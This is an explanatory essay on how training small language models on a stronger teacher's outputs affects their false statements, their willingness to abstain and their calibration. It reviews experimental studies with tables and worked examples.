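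Goldberg then applied this argument to open models trained on GPT outputs. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning partly to teach its models to abstain when they didn't know the answer. A student that copies their outputs learns abstentions that match the GPT model's knowledge instead of its own. It may make up answers to questions that only the GPT model could answer, and abstain on questions that only the student could answer.

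### A hundred questions

Suppose a teacher model has the information to answer 90 of 100 questions, and a student model has the information to answer 40 of those 90. The teacher answers its 90 questions and abstains on the other 10.

| Who knows the answer | Questions | Teacher's reply | Reply that fits the student's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | Answer | Answer |
| Only the teacher | 50 | Answer | Abstain |
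| Neither | 10 | Abstain | Abstain |

On the 60 questions that the student doesn't know, its training data contain 50 answers and 10 abstentions. If it can't tell which of the 60 the teacher also failed to answer, it imitates the teacher best by answering each with a probability of 50/60, or 83%. Given 100 new questions with the same mix of known and unknown, it will guess on about 50 when the software samples its replies. If one guess in ten is right, about 45 of its answers will be false. If the training labels had been based on the student's own knowledge, all 60 would have been abstentions.

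The software usually builds a reply by choosing the most likely token at each step, which makes things worse. Openings such as "She was born in" have a combined probability of 83%, against 17% for "I don't know", so the student starts to answer all 60 questions. With ten equally likely years, each complete answer has a probability of only 8%, so "I don't know" is more likely than any of them. But the software chooses the opening first, and after "She was born in" the next step is to give a year.

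If the 10 questions the teacher can't answer have something in common, such as being about painters whose lives nobody recorded, the student might do a little better by learning to abstain on questions like those. It would still guess on the other 50, because nothing in the teacher's text marks them as difficult.

The reverse error occurs where the student knows more than its teacher. Suppose the student knows 45 answers in a field and the teacher knows only 10 of them, perhaps because the student's original training included newer documents. The teacher will then abstain on 35 questions that the student could answer. The student will learn to withhold about 35 answers when sampling, and all 45 when it chooses the most likely reply. Gao thought this error was generally less dangerous, although it can make a model look more ignorant than it is. The same student can make both errors, overclaiming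 in one field and withholding answers in another.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none. A student trained on labels that matched its knowledge exactly would therefore still make some mistakes, and the gap between teacher and student described in the example is an additional cause of guessing.

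### Testing the prediction

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that when a model can't easily learn the answers to unfamiliar training questions, it lowers its loss by learning one blind guess for all of them. That guess is the mix of replies that best fits the unfamiliar examples on average. The model should then fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

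In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and used the original model's performance to measure how unfamiliar each question was. The first copy's training data had correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second copy's data differed only in the unfamiliar questions, where half the correct answers were B and half were C. Both copies favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters, while the second moved towards half B and half C.

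The researchers also used TriviaQA, a collection of short trivia questions. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another copy was trained with "I don't know" in place of the answer to any question the original model had failed more than six times out of twelve. It abstained more often as the questions became less familiar. The most informative result for distillation came from a control trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, placed at random. It learned to abstain, but how often it did so did not depend on how unfamiliar the question was.

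When a teacher abstains, a small student should usually abstain too, since it seldom knows what its teacher doesn't. But in the example above, the teacher abstains on only 10 of the 60 questions where the student should. Adding more "I don't know" replies to the training data won't help much unless they're for questions the student can't answer.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism, although their scope is limited. They used one modest-sized model and took the true answers from existing datasets rather than from a teacher model. The source of the answers matters less than it may seem, because the argument depends only on whether the student has the knowledge its training answers require. Kang and colleagues also note that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions, while many real questions are partly familiar.

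### When new facts damage old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how fine-tuning a model on facts new to it affects its existing knowledge. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and simple questions about facts such as birthplaces and capital cities. They asked the model each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and classified a fact as Unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different proportions of Unknown facts.

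The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the Unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned all of them, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple linear formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation:

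$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Accuracy is in percent, $N$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the training set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by about four points. In that case, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

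The damage was largest when every training example was Unknown. Accuracy on the facts the model had originally known best was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. When the researchers trained the model only on facts it knew well, this accuracy stayed above 98%. These figures contradict Goldberg's assumption that memorising individual answers is harmless. Accuracy also fell by up to six points on types of question absent from the training data, so learning where some places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues saw this as support for the view that the model had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge.

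That interpretation goes further than Gao's argument. If a student knows a fact, $P(k)$ puts nearly all its weight on the right value, and imitating the teacher produces the right answer. The argument predicts guesses about things the student doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues measured new errors about things the student did know, which may have had another cause.

Later work has reproduced the damage in other models. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning on new individuals quickly lowered a model's performance on those it already knew, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old examples into the training data helped only partly. In the same study, models made overconfident wrong predictions as soon as they began to acquire facts.

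Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, controlled the model's knowledge more tightly by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about 2,000 of them and kept the rest unknown. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes, using only unknown people for one attribute. After three passes through the data, the model's accuracy on that attribute had fallen by more than half for people it had learned about. A few unknown examples did much more damage when the training set had no known examples of the same attribute.

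Dang and colleagues also examined the model's attention, which is roughly how much weight it gives each part of the question when producing an answer. Training on unknown people reduced its attention to the person's name. A model that ignores the name and supplies a plausible university is behaving much like the blind guessing that Kang and colleagues describe. Errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, regardless of meaning. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on similarly worded variants of a reasoning task but by only 6 or 7 on differently worded ones.

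### Bad habits or interference?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, challenge the idea that a habit of guessing causes the damage. They first repeated the main result with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that Dang and colleagues used. Its accuracy on facts it had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned unknown facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts.

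They then taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers beginning with "Loc". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real facts by 39 points, but the identifiers lowered it by four at most. If learning to answer without knowledge were the cause, the identifiers should have done about as much harm. With 10,000 places, the researchers also tried names that mixed real pieces with random ones. The loss in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 points to 10.3 as the names became more like those of real cities.

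Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference between memories. In their simplified account, the model stores each fact as a link between an internal representation of the name, called a key, and an answer. A training step on a new fact also changes the score of every answer $y$ to an old question, by this amount:

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

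Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the internal directions for answer $y$ and for the new fact's answer, and $\bar{u}$ is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the two keys overlap. The key for Bergadena overlaps with the key for Milan, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also makes it more likely to answer Greece for Milan. The key for a random identifier overlaps much less with Milan's, so teaching a fact about it has little effect on the answer for Milan.

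Interference is probably the main cause of the damage in this experiment. The model's internal representations of known places shifted by about 11% when it learned realistic names, but by only about 5% when it learned identifiers, and most of that 5% came from learning the question format. The habit explanation could still be right if a habit learned on strange identifiers doesn't carry over to ordinary cities, but these shifts give some reason to doubt it. Interference may also account for some of Dang and colleagues' results, since their invented people had realistic names too.

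None of this counts against Gao's argument, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known well before fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues' results are better evidence on whether it would guess about things it had never known. A student trained on a better-informed teacher's answers may both guess about things it doesn't know and forget some of what it knew.

The forgetting may be fairly modest in practice. Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's training data. Another model had written these examples, so this was ordinary output distillation. Accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level, while the quality of the model's replies improved. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself kept the final drop from the peak to 1.7 points.

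### Does the student still register its uncertainty?

A student might copy only the teacher's tone and keep an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty. The derivation above allows for this, since the painter student's probabilities were calibrated even though its sentences weren't. Similarly, in Kang and colleagues' MMLU experiment, the model trained on evenly distributed answer letters gave each of the four options a probability close to 25% on the least familiar questions, which is reasonable when the answer is unknown. Schulman also thought that models can often detect whether they have learned the answer to a simple question.

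If this is generally true, the problem is easier to fix, because a developer could use the student's probabilities to decide when it should hedge. But those probabilities are reliable only if the unfamiliar training questions resemble the ones the student will face. The copy that learned to answer B or C put most of its probability on those two letters even when the right answer was A or D.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised a different objection. Schulman's account seemed to assume that fine-tuning doesn't change the model's stored facts, but training that updates all of a model's parameters can add the missing fact, just as its original training did. Gekhman and colleagues did update all the parameters, and their model eventually learned every fact in its training set. But this barely helped it with other facts it lacked, and it never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.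 A student can therefore learn the answers its teacher gave and still lack the facts it needs to answer a question about another painter.

### Can reinforcement learning undo the habit?

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers and can penalize invented facts, so Goldberg expected it to discourage guessing. One reader pointed out that in OpenAI's tests of InstructGPT, an early assistant, models trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than those also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model. Such results probably occur because, as Schulman suggested, human raters reward what sounds right, and a ranking of two answers doesn't show how much worse a false one is.

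Kang and colleagues showed how much the outcome depends on the scoring. In two versions of their experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in one version, but in the other it scored zero. If $p$ is the probability that an answer is right, its expected score is:

$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

When abstaining loses 3 points, answering scores better on average if there is any chance of being right. When abstaining loses nothing, answering scores better only if the probability $p$ of being right is above 0.6. Accordingly, on unfamiliar questions, the models that lost points for abstaining guessed at random, while the models that lost none abstained. Ordinary exam scoring, which gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, has the same effect as penalising abstention, because a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

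A suitable reward may still fail if the student never abstains, because there will be no abstentions to reward. Goldberg foresaw this problem, which also affects on-policy distillation. Kang and colleagues avoided it by first training their models to abstain 40% to 50% of the time. Gao had identified another obstacle. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving far from its starting point during reinforcement learning, which discourages corrections to its confidence as much as any other change.

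For longer texts, developers often need a reward model, which predicts how good an answer is. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to write short biographies and plot summaries, using two reward models also based on Llama 2 7B. One was trained on GPT-3.5's answers and the other on Llama's own. An automatic fact-checker labelled both sets. GPT-3.5's answers could contain true statements that Llama could not verify, so the reward model trained on them learned to score unfamiliar claims too highly. Llama's answers about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the other reward model learned to give such claims low scores. The table gives the share of the final models' statements that were true.

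| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| With a reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| With a reward model trained on Llama's answers | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the more conservative reward model made far fewer false statements than the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and at least as many true ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce the guessing that imitation teaches, but the reward model can have the same kind of knowledge mismatch if it is trained on a better-informed model's answers.

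## Do students of stronger teachers state more falsehoods?

In most tests, students of stronger teachers state more falsehoods when they have to answer from memory. In the most direct test, *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) trained the same small model on labels that fitted its own knowledge and, separately, on labels that fitted a larger model's. With the larger model's labels, it gave roughly twice as many wrong answers, but also more right ones. Studies of small models trained on the output of reasoning models mostly found similar results, although several of them measured something slightly different from false statements. The effect seems to disappear when the prompt contains the information the student needs.

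### One student, two sets of labels

Wee and Baghdadi used LLaMA 7B as the student and LLaMA 13B as the better-informed model. They took their questions from TriviaQA and set aside a fifth of them for testing. Each model tried to answer every training question. If its reply contained an accepted answer, the researchers used that answer as the training label. Otherwise, they used "I don't know". This gave them two versions of the training set, one for each model. Suppose 13B correctly names Churchill Downs as the site of the 1988 Breeders' Cup, while 7B says California. Training on the 13B labels then teaches the student to answer "Churchill Downs", while training on the 7B labels teaches it to say "I don't know".

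They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each version for one to five epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on 17,524 new questions. On average, the 13B labels raised the number of wrong answers by 125% and the number of right answers by 11%, and lowered the number of abstentions by 16%. Each pair in the table lists the student trained on 7B labels first and the student trained on 13B labels second. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

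| Epochs | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong share of attempted answers | Extra right answers per extra wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,205 → 8,390 | 675 → 1,168 | 8.6% → 12.2% | 2.4 |
| 2 | 7,019 → 7,904 | 1,072 → 1,546 | 13.2% → 16.4% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7,362 → 7,495 | 704 → 1,459 | 8.7% → 16.3% | 0.2 |
| 4 | 7,016 → 7,887 | 643 → 2,150 | 8.4% → 21.4% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6,614 → 7,475 | 426 → 1,134 | 6.1% → 13.2% | 1.2 |

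A student that attempts more questions will usually make more mistakes, so the share of attempts that are wrong is more informative than the number of wrong answers. That share was higher with 13B labels than with 7B labels at every training length. After one epoch, the student trained on 13B labels attempted 1,678 more questions than the student trained on 7B labels and gave 493 more wrong answers, equal to 29% of the additional attempts. The student trained on 7B labels was wrong on only 8.6% of its attempts. Across all five training lengths, about half of the additional attempts were wrong, which suggests that the student was often guessing on questions it would otherwise have declined.

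It seems clear that students gave more wrong answers when trained on 13B labels than on 7B labels. The lowest count with 13B labels (1,134) was higher than the highest with 7B labels (1,072). The size of the increase is much less certain. It ranged from 44% to 234% with no steady trend, and Wee and Baghdadi give only one result for each training length.

Whether the trade is a bad one depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Let a right answer earn one point, an abstention nothing, and a wrong answer lose $c$ points. The 13B labels then give the better student when:

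$$c < \frac{\text{extra right answers}}{\text{extra wrong answers}}$$

Ordinary exam scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers ($c = 0$), so the 13B labels always score higher. If a wrong answer cancels out a right one ($c = 1$), the 13B labels make almost no difference to the total over the five training lengths, adding 3,935 right answers and 3,937 wrong ones. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, which is equivalent to $c = 1.5$. By that standard, the 13B labels are better after one or two epochs and worse after three, four or five. The 13B labels would be a reasonable choice for a pub quiz app, but not for questions about drug doses.

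The student with 7B labels probably knew many of the other student's extra right answers but withheld them, since Gekhman and colleagues found that learning one fact does little to help a model with others. Each label came from a single reply, so an unlucky wrong guess by LLaMA 7B could turn a fact it half knew into an "I don't know". Its own labels seem to have made the student somewhat too cautious, which explains part of the gap between the two students.

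Wee and Baghdadi attribute the fall in abstentions to the 13B training set having fewer "I don't know" labels. This is compatible with the knowledge mismatch explanation, which predicts that shortage.

The experiment covers only one pair of models and one dataset, and the gap between the models was small. In Gudibande and colleagues' tests, LLaMA 13B started only three points ahead of LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions. A frontier teacher would know far more than its student, so by this argument the effect should be larger, but this experiment can't confirm that. The student also never saw text that the teacher had composed freely. The researchers checked every reply against an answer key and replaced the 13B model's mistakes with honest abstentions. Someone who trains on a chatbot's raw output gets the chatbot's errors too, and probably far fewer admissions of ignorance.

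### Students of reasoning models on factual questions

DeepSeek published no factual recall scores for the students of its R1 model. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four of these students and a distilled Qwen3 model on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with no supporting text. They compared each model with its base model. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after distillation.

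| Student | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, taught by R1 | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen 14B, taught by R1 | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen 32B, taught by R1 | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 70B, taught by R1 | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

Averaged over the two tests, every student lost accuracy, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points. The Llama 8B student lost by far the most. A language model judged the answers by meaning, so wording is less likely to explain this drop than the 2023 drop on Natural Questions.

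R1 itself improved on DeepSeek-V3, the same company's model without long reasoning, scoring 28.5% against 23.8% on SimpleQA and 79.0% against 76.8% on TriviaQA. Reasoning at length can evidently help a model recall facts, perhaps because it can try several ways of remembering a name. Yao and colleagues suggest that R1's students learned to imitate the form of this reasoning without learning to search their own memory. All four models in the study that had both supervised training on reasoning and reinforcement learning improved on both tests, which fits that suggestion. However, the researchers compared only finished models, which differed in their data and in many other ways.

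Yao and colleagues call these losses hallucination, but they measured accuracy, which also falls when a student abstains more often. Some failures contained no statement. The researchers found that a distilled Qwen 7B model kept rewording the same faulty line of thought in 9.7% of its wrong answers on SimpleQA and 17.9% on TriviaQA. A model that repeats itself this way can run out of space before it answers.

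They also compared confidence with accuracy for two of the students. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. Expected calibration error rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3 14B and from 0.112 to 0.127 for R1's Qwen 14B student. The second increase is small enough to ignore. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that distillation on reasoning can reduce a small model's factual recall, but weaker evidence that the model makes up answers to replace what it lost.

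### False steps behind right answers

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) directly counted a medical student model's false statements before and after distillation. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write two worked solutions to each of 10,178 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these solutions, then tested it on 1,273 new questions. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% on a single answer, and from 74.7% to 84.1% on a majority vote among 64 answers.

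The researchers then split the written reasoning into steps and had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, check each one. They gave it the question, the correct option and a single step at a time, and told it to ignore tone and fluency. Two clinical experts separately labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the percentage of steps that contained a factual error.

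| Checked by | Student before distillation | Student after distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |
| First expert | 22.8 | 35.8 | 4.4 |
| Second expert | 23.7 | 36.6 | 8.3 |

The experts were more lenient than the language model, but they found a gap in the same direction, of about 13 points. In one case, the student chose the correct option both before and after distillation, but afterwards it confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. A reader who checked only the final answer would have missed the error. Hedging words were about as common as before, so the wording would not have alerted the reader either.

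Jiang and colleagues tested several benign explanations for the gap. On questions that the student got right both before and after training, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so wrong final answers don't explain the increase. Most of the gap also remained when they hid the correct option from the judge or rewrote the steps in a different tone. Part of the gap came from the 4.3% of solutions that the teacher had written after seeing the correct option, which encourages it to argue towards a known conclusion. Without those solutions, the average increase per question fell from 16.0 points to 11.8 on a sample of 500 questions. The distilled student also wrote fewer steps, about 7.0 per answer instead of 8.8, so the number of faulty steps per answer rose less steeply than the error rate, from roughly 2.7 to 3.5.

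The student made more errors when its teacher was stronger, as we would expect if a knowledge mismatch were the cause. When taught by Qwen3-14B, a weaker model than DeepSeek, it made errors in 41.1% of its steps, about halfway between the rates for the untrained student and the one taught by DeepSeek. But Qwen3-14B comes from the student's own model family, so its more familiar style could explain some of the difference. Two larger students were affected less, with error rates rising from 31.5% to 37.9% for a 14B student and from 22.8% to 30.6% for a 32B one.

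Some students did not get worse. After distillation, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the exam questions rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and the share of its steps with errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues think it was weak enough to gain basic competence from the teacher's solutions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6%. They think the danger arises when a capable student copies an expert's way of arguing in a field where the final answer confirms few of the claims leading to it. The error rate rose most in steps that proposed or weighed possible diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. A multiple-choice key can confirm that the diagnosis is right, but not that the student had good reasons for rejecting the other three options.

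### Questions that nobody could answer

An honest model should also decline when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something unknown. The main measure was abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model withheld a definite answer, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

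The table compares two reasoning models, R1's 70-billion-parameter student and s1.1, with the ordinary assistants their developers made them from. The s1.1 model is a later version of s1-32B, which learned competition mathematics from a thousand worked solutions.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Llama 70B, taught by R1 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
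| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Both reasoning models became slightly better at answering and much worse at declining to answer. They declined less reliably even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on, and often invented the missing details. Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer made it more accurate but did not improve its abstention recall, and sometimes lowered it. An automatic judge decided what counted as abstaining and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so modest differences between models are unreliable, but the falls of 20 and 28 points are much larger than that.

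A knowledge mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher doesn't know the dog's weight either. A more likely cause is that worked solutions nearly always end in an answer, so a student trained on them sees few problems it should decline. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect a similar cause in ordinary assistants. After supervised fine-tuning, models in the open Tülu 3 family, which has a released copy from each stage of training, abstained much less often on questions with missing context, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions.

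Reasoning training without a teacher may do less damage. The reinforcement learning stage lowered Tülu's average abstention recall by only one or two points, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 0.66, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o. Both comparisons are loose because Tülu's reinforcement learning was much narrower than R1's and OpenAI has not disclosed how o1 relates to GPT-4o.

In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) later compared reasoning models from six families, including R1's 8B Llama student, with their ordinary versions. The reasoning versions had a much larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained, even though they were told in the prompt that information might be missing. Not all six learned by distillation, so the problem appears to extend to other kinds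 of reasoning training.

The models often detected that information was missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that a model needed at most about a quarter of its reasoning to identify what was missing. The model might then estimate a typical value, such as the usual number of students on a campus, and use it in the calculation. Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning of R1's student and s1.1 than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on that information.

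A student can also express doubt about a fact in its reasoning and then leave that doubt out of its answer. Yao and colleagues asked R1's Qwen 32B student who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band of the 1920s. Its reasoning settled on Freddie Keppard, with a note that it wasn't entirely confident, but its answer named Fred Hager without a hedge. (The researchers list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.) Answers that contradict the reasoning are rare, at under 2% of the errors they examined in a distilled 7B model. Lost hedges are a more ordinary failure and probably easier to correct. When Tsvilodub and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for stopping once their reasoning had identified a gap, abstention improved in all four models they trained, including R1's 8B student, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points.

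### How much of the difference is size?

Small models state more falsehoods than large ones whether or not they had a teacher. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in 25 models. The benchmark picks a random entry from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and prompts the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. If the answer bears too little resemblance to a reference description of the subject, it counts as an entity-level hallucination, which roughly means that the model is writing about something it doesn't recognise. The entity-level hallucination rate leaves out abstentions.

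Models of 8 to 32 billion parameters had an average entity-level hallucination rate of 54.75%, compared with 11.91% for large proprietary models. The gap in errors on the requested details was smaller, about 25 points, because large models usually recognise the subject but still get details wrong. A small student would therefore look far less truthful than a frontier teacher even if distillation had done it no harm. Measuring the effect of distillation requires comparing the student with itself before training, or with a copy of the same size that was trained differently. Wee and Baghdadi, Yao and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all did this. Robertson and colleagues did not test any model before and after distillation, so their figures show how large the effect of size can be but not how much distillation adds.

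Their full results also show that models of similar size can hallucinate at very different rates. Llama 3.3 70B had an entity-level hallucination rate of 27%, while Qwen2.5 72B had a rate of 55%. Models with similar knowledge can also differ, depending on what they do when they don't know. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote an overview that matched the subject for 38.8% of the questions, so they seem to have recognised about the same number of subjects. But Llama abstained on 31% of the questions and Gemma on under 3%. As a result, 30% of Llama's replies were entity-level hallucinations, compared with 59% of Gemma's.

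Size has surprisingly little effect on how often a model abstains when it should. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, abstention recall was 0.66 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 0.64 with 70 billion and 0.68 with 405 billion. A small model has more gaps in its knowledge mostly because of its size, but whether it abstains when it reaches one depends mostly on training, which is where a teacher can do harm. Abstaining also has drawbacks. GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, declined 56% of Robertson and colleagues' questions and still had an entity-level hallucination rate of 50% on the rest.

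### When the prompt contains the answer

Training on a stronger model's answers does not always make a student less truthful. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) built a customer service assistant that answers questions about a Samsung television. For each question, the software retrieves a passage from the user manual and adds it to the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on 416 questions and answers that GPT-4o had written from the manual, and another copy on 416 that Llama 3 8B had written itself. GPT-4o corrected both sets, so the second copy also had some help from a stronger model.

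Three linguistics students then checked 100 answers from each model and marked as hallucinated any that contained information absent from the manual.

| Model | Hallucinated answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no fine-tuning | 13 |
| Fine-tuned on answers to questions written by people | 13–14 |
| Fine-tuned on GPT-4o's questions and answers | 9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own questions and answers | 7 |
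| Fine-tuned on its own, with added "I don't know" examples | 6 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 9 |

The student taught by GPT-4o hallucinated exactly as often as its teacher and in four fewer answers in a hundred than the untrained model. That difference could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that distillation did no harm than that it helped.

The outcome should differ here because the prompt supplies the fact that the student would otherwise have to guess, so teacher and student have the same information. The student can best imitate the teacher by finding the answer in the passage and repeating it, which is also honest. Goldberg excluded such tasks from his argument for the same reason. The mismatch would return if GPT-4o added facts from its own memory, because the student would then learn to embellish the manual with details it could not check.

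*Hide to See* (2026) reports a similar result for images. Distilling an 8-billion-parameter model that processes images into a 2-billion-parameter student barely changed the student's accuracy on a test of object hallucination, from 88.5% to 88.7%. The student had the image as input, so it needed little information that only its teacher had.

Some differences between teacher and student remain even when the source is supplied. Lewis and colleagues suspected that a model learns more reliably from text resembling its own, and they tested this by mixing the two training sets in two ways. One mixture used examples that were relatively predictable to Llama 3, and the other used relatively surprising ones. Half of each mixture came from GPT-4o. The manual supported 91.0% of the claims made by the student trained on predictable examples and 88.3% of those made by the student trained on surprising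 ones. The gap is small but statistically significant, and missing knowledge is unlikely to have caused it, since both students had the relevant passages.

Retrieval can also return the wrong page. To prepare for this, Lewis and colleagues took 100 training questions, replaced the correct passage with a random one, and had Llama 3 write a reply explaining that the manual section didn't contain the answer. Adding these examples raised the number of satisfactory replies from 82 to 91 out of 100. It is much easier to teach a model to abstain when the passage lacks the answer than when its memory does, because the right label is the same for every model that reads the page.

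## Does a student take over its teacher's confidence?

A student doesn't automatically become as confident as its teacher. If it learns from the teacher's full token probabilities, it can end up less confident than an ordinary model of its size and better at prediction. If it learns only the teacher's most likely answers, much of the uncertainty can disappear. Confidence that the teacher states in words is probably the easiest kind to pass on to a student that has no grounds for it. However, in the main experiments on stated confidence, the teacher was the same model as the student but had extra information, and the results are milder than the researchers suggest.

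### How doubt survives in token probabilities

Suppose a student can't tell two minor painters apart. For one, the teacher gives a probability of 0.95 to a birth year of 1912 and 0.05 to 1921. For the other, it reverses those probabilities. As in Gao's argument, a student that has to treat the two questions alike does best by averaging, here over the teacher's two distributions, so it gives each year a probability of 0.5. The teacher was nearly certain both times, but the student is less confident because it knows less. If the teacher's probabilities are accurate, the average will be accurate too.

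A student trained only on its teacher's top choices does not take over the teacher's confidence. Suppose 100 plots of forest look identical in a dataset, and the teacher gives each a 0.7 chance of being spruce and a 0.3 chance of being pine. If the developer samples a label for each plot, about 70 labels will be spruce and 30 pine, and a student that learns the overall pattern will roughly match the teacher's probabilities. If the developer takes the most likely label every time, all 100 will be spruce. The student will then label every plot spruce with full confidence and, if the teacher's probabilities were accurate, be wrong on about 30 of them.

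Cui and Pei ran an experiment much like this one. They trained a teacher on real data about forest plots, then trained a student on the teacher's top choices. Both models were logistic regressions, a simple kind of classifier, and both were right about 72% of the time. Entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities are and is zero for complete certainty. It averaged 0.80 for the teacher and 0.41 for the student. On a set of handwritten digits, the student's average entropy was also less than half the teacher's. With small neural networks, entropy halved from teacher to student on the forest data but rose slightly on the digits.

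Cui and Pei conclude that the students largely preserved their teachers' uncertainty, because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two average entropies overlap. But those standard deviations measure how much entropy varies between test examples. With 10,000 examples, the error in each average is about a hundred times smaller, roughly 0.003, so a drop of 0.39 can't be sampling noise. Entropy doesn't measure calibration, but if the teacher was well calibrated, a student with half the entropy and the same accuracy must be overconfident.

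Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) also found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that calibration differs between language models trained on a teacher's full distribution and those trained on its top choice.

### One sampled answer per question

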